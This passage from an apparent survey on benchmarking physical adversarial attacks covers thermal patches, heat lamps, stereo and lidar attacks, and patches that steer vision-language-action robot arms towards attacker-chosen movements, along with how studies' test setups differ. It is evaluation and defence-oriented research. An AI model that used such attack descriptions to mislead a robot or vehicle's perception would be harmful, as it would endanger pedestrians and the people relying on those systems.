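For a thermal image, the conversion from pixel values to degrees depends on what else is in view. If brightness rises evenly with temperature between the coldest and hottest points, a limit of 8/255 corresponds to 0.8°C in a scene that ranges from 10°C to 35°C. If an object at 80°C enters the view, the same limit corresponds to 2.2°C. With histogram equalization, no single conversion exists even for one image, because the camera gives more brightness levels to some temperatures than to others.

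A pixel limit also lets the attacker alter every pixel independently, which nobody can do with heat or printed boards, but it rules out most of the physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated. In the worked example of the heat lamp, the pedestrian's brightness fell from 164 to 43, a change of 121 steps. A repeating pattern that shifts a surface's measured depth from 3 to 21 metres changes an 80-metre depth map by 57 steps. Both changes exceed a limit of 8/255, so a model could pass a test at that limit and remain vulnerable to both attacks.

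### Limits in physical units

Wang and colleagues limit a physical attack by how suspicious it looks to people, rather than by a small limit on pixel changes. This works for a poster or a T-shirt, but people can't see heat or near-infrared light, so an invisible attack could meet this limit at any strength.

A test could instead limit what the attacker brings to the scene:

| Attack | Limits the test could set |
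|---|---|
| Pattern worn against a thermal camera | Area, and difference in apparent temperature from the clothing |
| Heat source | Size, temperature, distance, length of exposure |
| Printed board in front of a stereo camera | Area, distance, lighting |
| Light aimed at a depth camera or lidar | Power reaching the sensor, wavelength, angle, distance |

Apparent temperature is a better unit than temperature for worn patterns because it covers both cooling packs and metal film.

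An object of width w at distance z spans fw/z pixels in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. With an f of 765, a patch 40 centimetres wide spans 61 pixels at 5 metres and 15 at 20 metres. Testers could therefore evaluate two cameras against the same attacker even if their images had different resolutions.

### Shared datasets, separate tests

Most studies choose a public dataset in place of a benchmark and define the rest of the test themselves, so their tests vary. Of the 29 attacks on visual perception tabulated in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of attacks and defences, only one is listed with thermal datasets, LLVIP and FLIR. The most common test environment, the driving simulator CARLA, is listed for five. Some of this variety is natural, since a lane detector and a tracking program need different data.

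Studies that use the same dataset may still run different tests. On clean FLIR images, the detector Faster R-CNN had a pedestrian AP of 0.73 in the heat-lamp study by Bhupathiraju and colleagues and 0.908 in the cold-patch study by Hu and colleagues. The cold-patch study kept only people more than 120 pixels tall, which left 1,011 pedestrians for training from a dataset of 10,228 images. People who appear larger are easier to detect, so the detector started from a much higher score in that study.

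Attack results on KITTI also can't be compared directly, because the studies use different measures. One study of printed stereo patches counts pixels whose estimated depth is far too large, another counts pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than a set margin, and the lidar studies count cars that are missed or falsely detected. These measures are all reasonable, but one can't be converted into another.

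Two thermal studies from 2026 show how little the headline figures reveal about which attack is stronger:

| | Cold patches | Insulated coat |
|---|---|---|
| Headline success rate | 92.59% | 80.1% indoors |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | YOLOv9 |
| People counted | Those the detector would normally find | Everyone |
| Distance | 4.8–8.4 m | 3–7 m |
| Recordings | 232 images, number of people not given | 100 videos of eight volunteers |
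| Same materials in random positions | Not tested | 26.5% |

The cold patches have the higher rate, but they were tested on a much older detector. The rates also depend on which people are counted. The coat study's detector missed 7.1% of people in ordinary clothes indoors. Assuming the coat also hid all of these people, excluding them would lower the coat's rate from 80.1% to (80.1 − 7.1)/(100 − 7.1), or 78.6%. The correction is small here because the detector missed few people in ordinary clothes.

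Hu and colleagues apparently excluded some of their physical images. They took 37 images at 7.2 metres but report a success rate of 96.55%, which matches 28 out of 29 but is not possible with 37. The rates at the four longest distances fit 125 images in total, although the researchers took 141. They don't explain how they decided which people the detector would have found without the patches.

### The universal patch as a benchmark

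Hu and colleagues say in their summary that their results provide a benchmark for robustness evaluation. The study has some elements of a benchmark. It uses five public datasets and nine detectors, reports each detector's clean score on FLIR, defines success explicitly, and runs three earlier attacks under the same conditions. Averaged over the five datasets, the new pattern hid 55.4% of people from YOLOv3, about 10 percentage points more than the best earlier attack.

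That comparison depends on choices that a benchmark would have to standardize, including how the earlier attacks are adapted and, especially, how large the pattern is. The earlier attacks normally fit their patches to each image, but Hu and colleagues adapted them to use one pattern for everyone. The standard pattern is a quarter as wide as the person is tall, or about 42 centimetres for someone 1.7 metres tall. Widening it to a third of the person's height and using a slightly finer grid raised its success rate on FLIR images from 62.4% to 78.3%, a larger gain than its lead over the earlier attack.

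The search also does not reliably find the most effective pattern. For the detector YOLOX, a pattern optimised on LLVIP images hid 53.5% of the people in that dataset, while one optimised on FLIR images hid 94.3% of them. If both tests used the same images, the first search missed a far better pattern, and its result greatly overstates YOLOX's robustness. AutoAttack combines four attacks to reduce this kind of error.

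Other researchers would need the same detectors and patterns to repeat the test. The datasets are public, but Hu and colleagues offer their additional data only on request. Their digital tests represent a cold patch as pure black, whatever the temperature of the scene, so the results are not limited to temperatures a real patch could reach. Later work can be compared against their figures, but the study does not yet provide a test that a robot maker could run.

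### Attacks on robot policies

Robotics research has moved towards vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements. Several studies attacked such models in 2026, and those that specify their sensors used colour images.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that look like ordinary pictures but steer a robot arm towards a movement chosen by the attacker. The real robot used in the tests had a single fixed colour camera. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes patches designed from only the first few frames of a robot's task. The physical test used a depth camera, the RealSense D455, but took only its colour images. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026)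 reports that placing a ball with an optimised surface texture in the robot's view reduced average task success by 31.2% to 39.9% for two models.

None of the three studies compares the same policy with and without depth, so their results don't show whether depth input would help. A printed patch lies flat, so a time-of-flight camera would record a flat surface, but a policy that relies mainly on colour might still follow the false pattern.

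The study by Han and colleagues does include a control that most thermal trials lack. These are failure rates on LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, for the model OpenVLA:

| Patch in the robot's view | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5% |
| Harmless picture | 39.5% |
| Earlier type of attack, adapted to black-box use | 42.3% |
| New black-box attack | 86.0% |

A harmless picture alone raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points, and the adapted attack raised it only slightly more. The new attack clearly has an effect beyond that of the picture.

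Unlike studies of thermal and depth attacks, these studies share a common set of tasks, LIBERO. Their attack success rates still don't match. In tests by Han and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 46.3% of the longest tasks without any patch, yet Wang and colleagues report that one of their comparison attacks succeeded only 12.0% of the time on the same group of tasks. Either the two studies count failures differently, or they started with models of very different quality. The attacker's goal also varies, and *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) distinguishes between forcing a particular movement and choosing which object the robot will fail to handle.

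### Official vehicle tests

The main rules for mandatory vehicle tests do not prescribe an attack on a camera or lidar. The United States standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127, as issued in 2024, includes pedestrian tests in the dark, in which a car with its headlamps on approaches a dummy. The procedure varies the speed, the headlamp beam and the dummy's movement, but includes no attempt to disturb the sensors. The tests for unnecessary braking use a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars, both ordinary causes of false alarms.

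UN Regulation No. 155, which governs vehicle cybersecurity in many countries, requires manufacturers to assess threats and test their security measures before a new type of vehicle receives approval. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The regulation does not specify a test with lamps, lasers or patterned objects, so how thoroughly a manufacturer tests its cameras against such attacks depends on its own risk assessment and on the authority that reviews it.

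### What a useful test would report

Guesmi and colleagues called for standardised benchmarks for physical attacks in 2023. Their survey and the one by Wang and colleagues name most of the details that such a benchmark would need, and RobustBench supplies the rules for scoring. For a system with depth or thermal sensors, a report would have to include at least:

- the physical limits on the attacker, and what the attacker knows about the sensors, models and defences;
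- the camera, its settings, the distances and angles, the lighting and the air temperature;
- results without an attack, with a harmless object, and with the same materials arranged at random;
- results with each channel attacked alone and with all of them attacked together, compared with a system that uses only the intact channel;
- the number of people, places and separate approaches, and which cases the researchers excluded;
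- the outcome for the whole machine, such as a collision or an unnecessary stop, as well as the detector's score.

The test should also try several attacks, including an adaptive one, and count an approach as a failure if any of them succeeds. Croce and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, that drew criticism for averaging over attacks. If three attacks each defeat a system in 30% of approaches, with no overlap, the average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who can choose among them succeeds 90% of the time.

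Repeated approaches matter more than repeated frames. If a vehicle stops correctly in all of 50 independent approaches, its true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 approaches without a failure. That would require a lot of driving, so a practical benchmark would probably use simulation to find the worst conditions and road-test only those.
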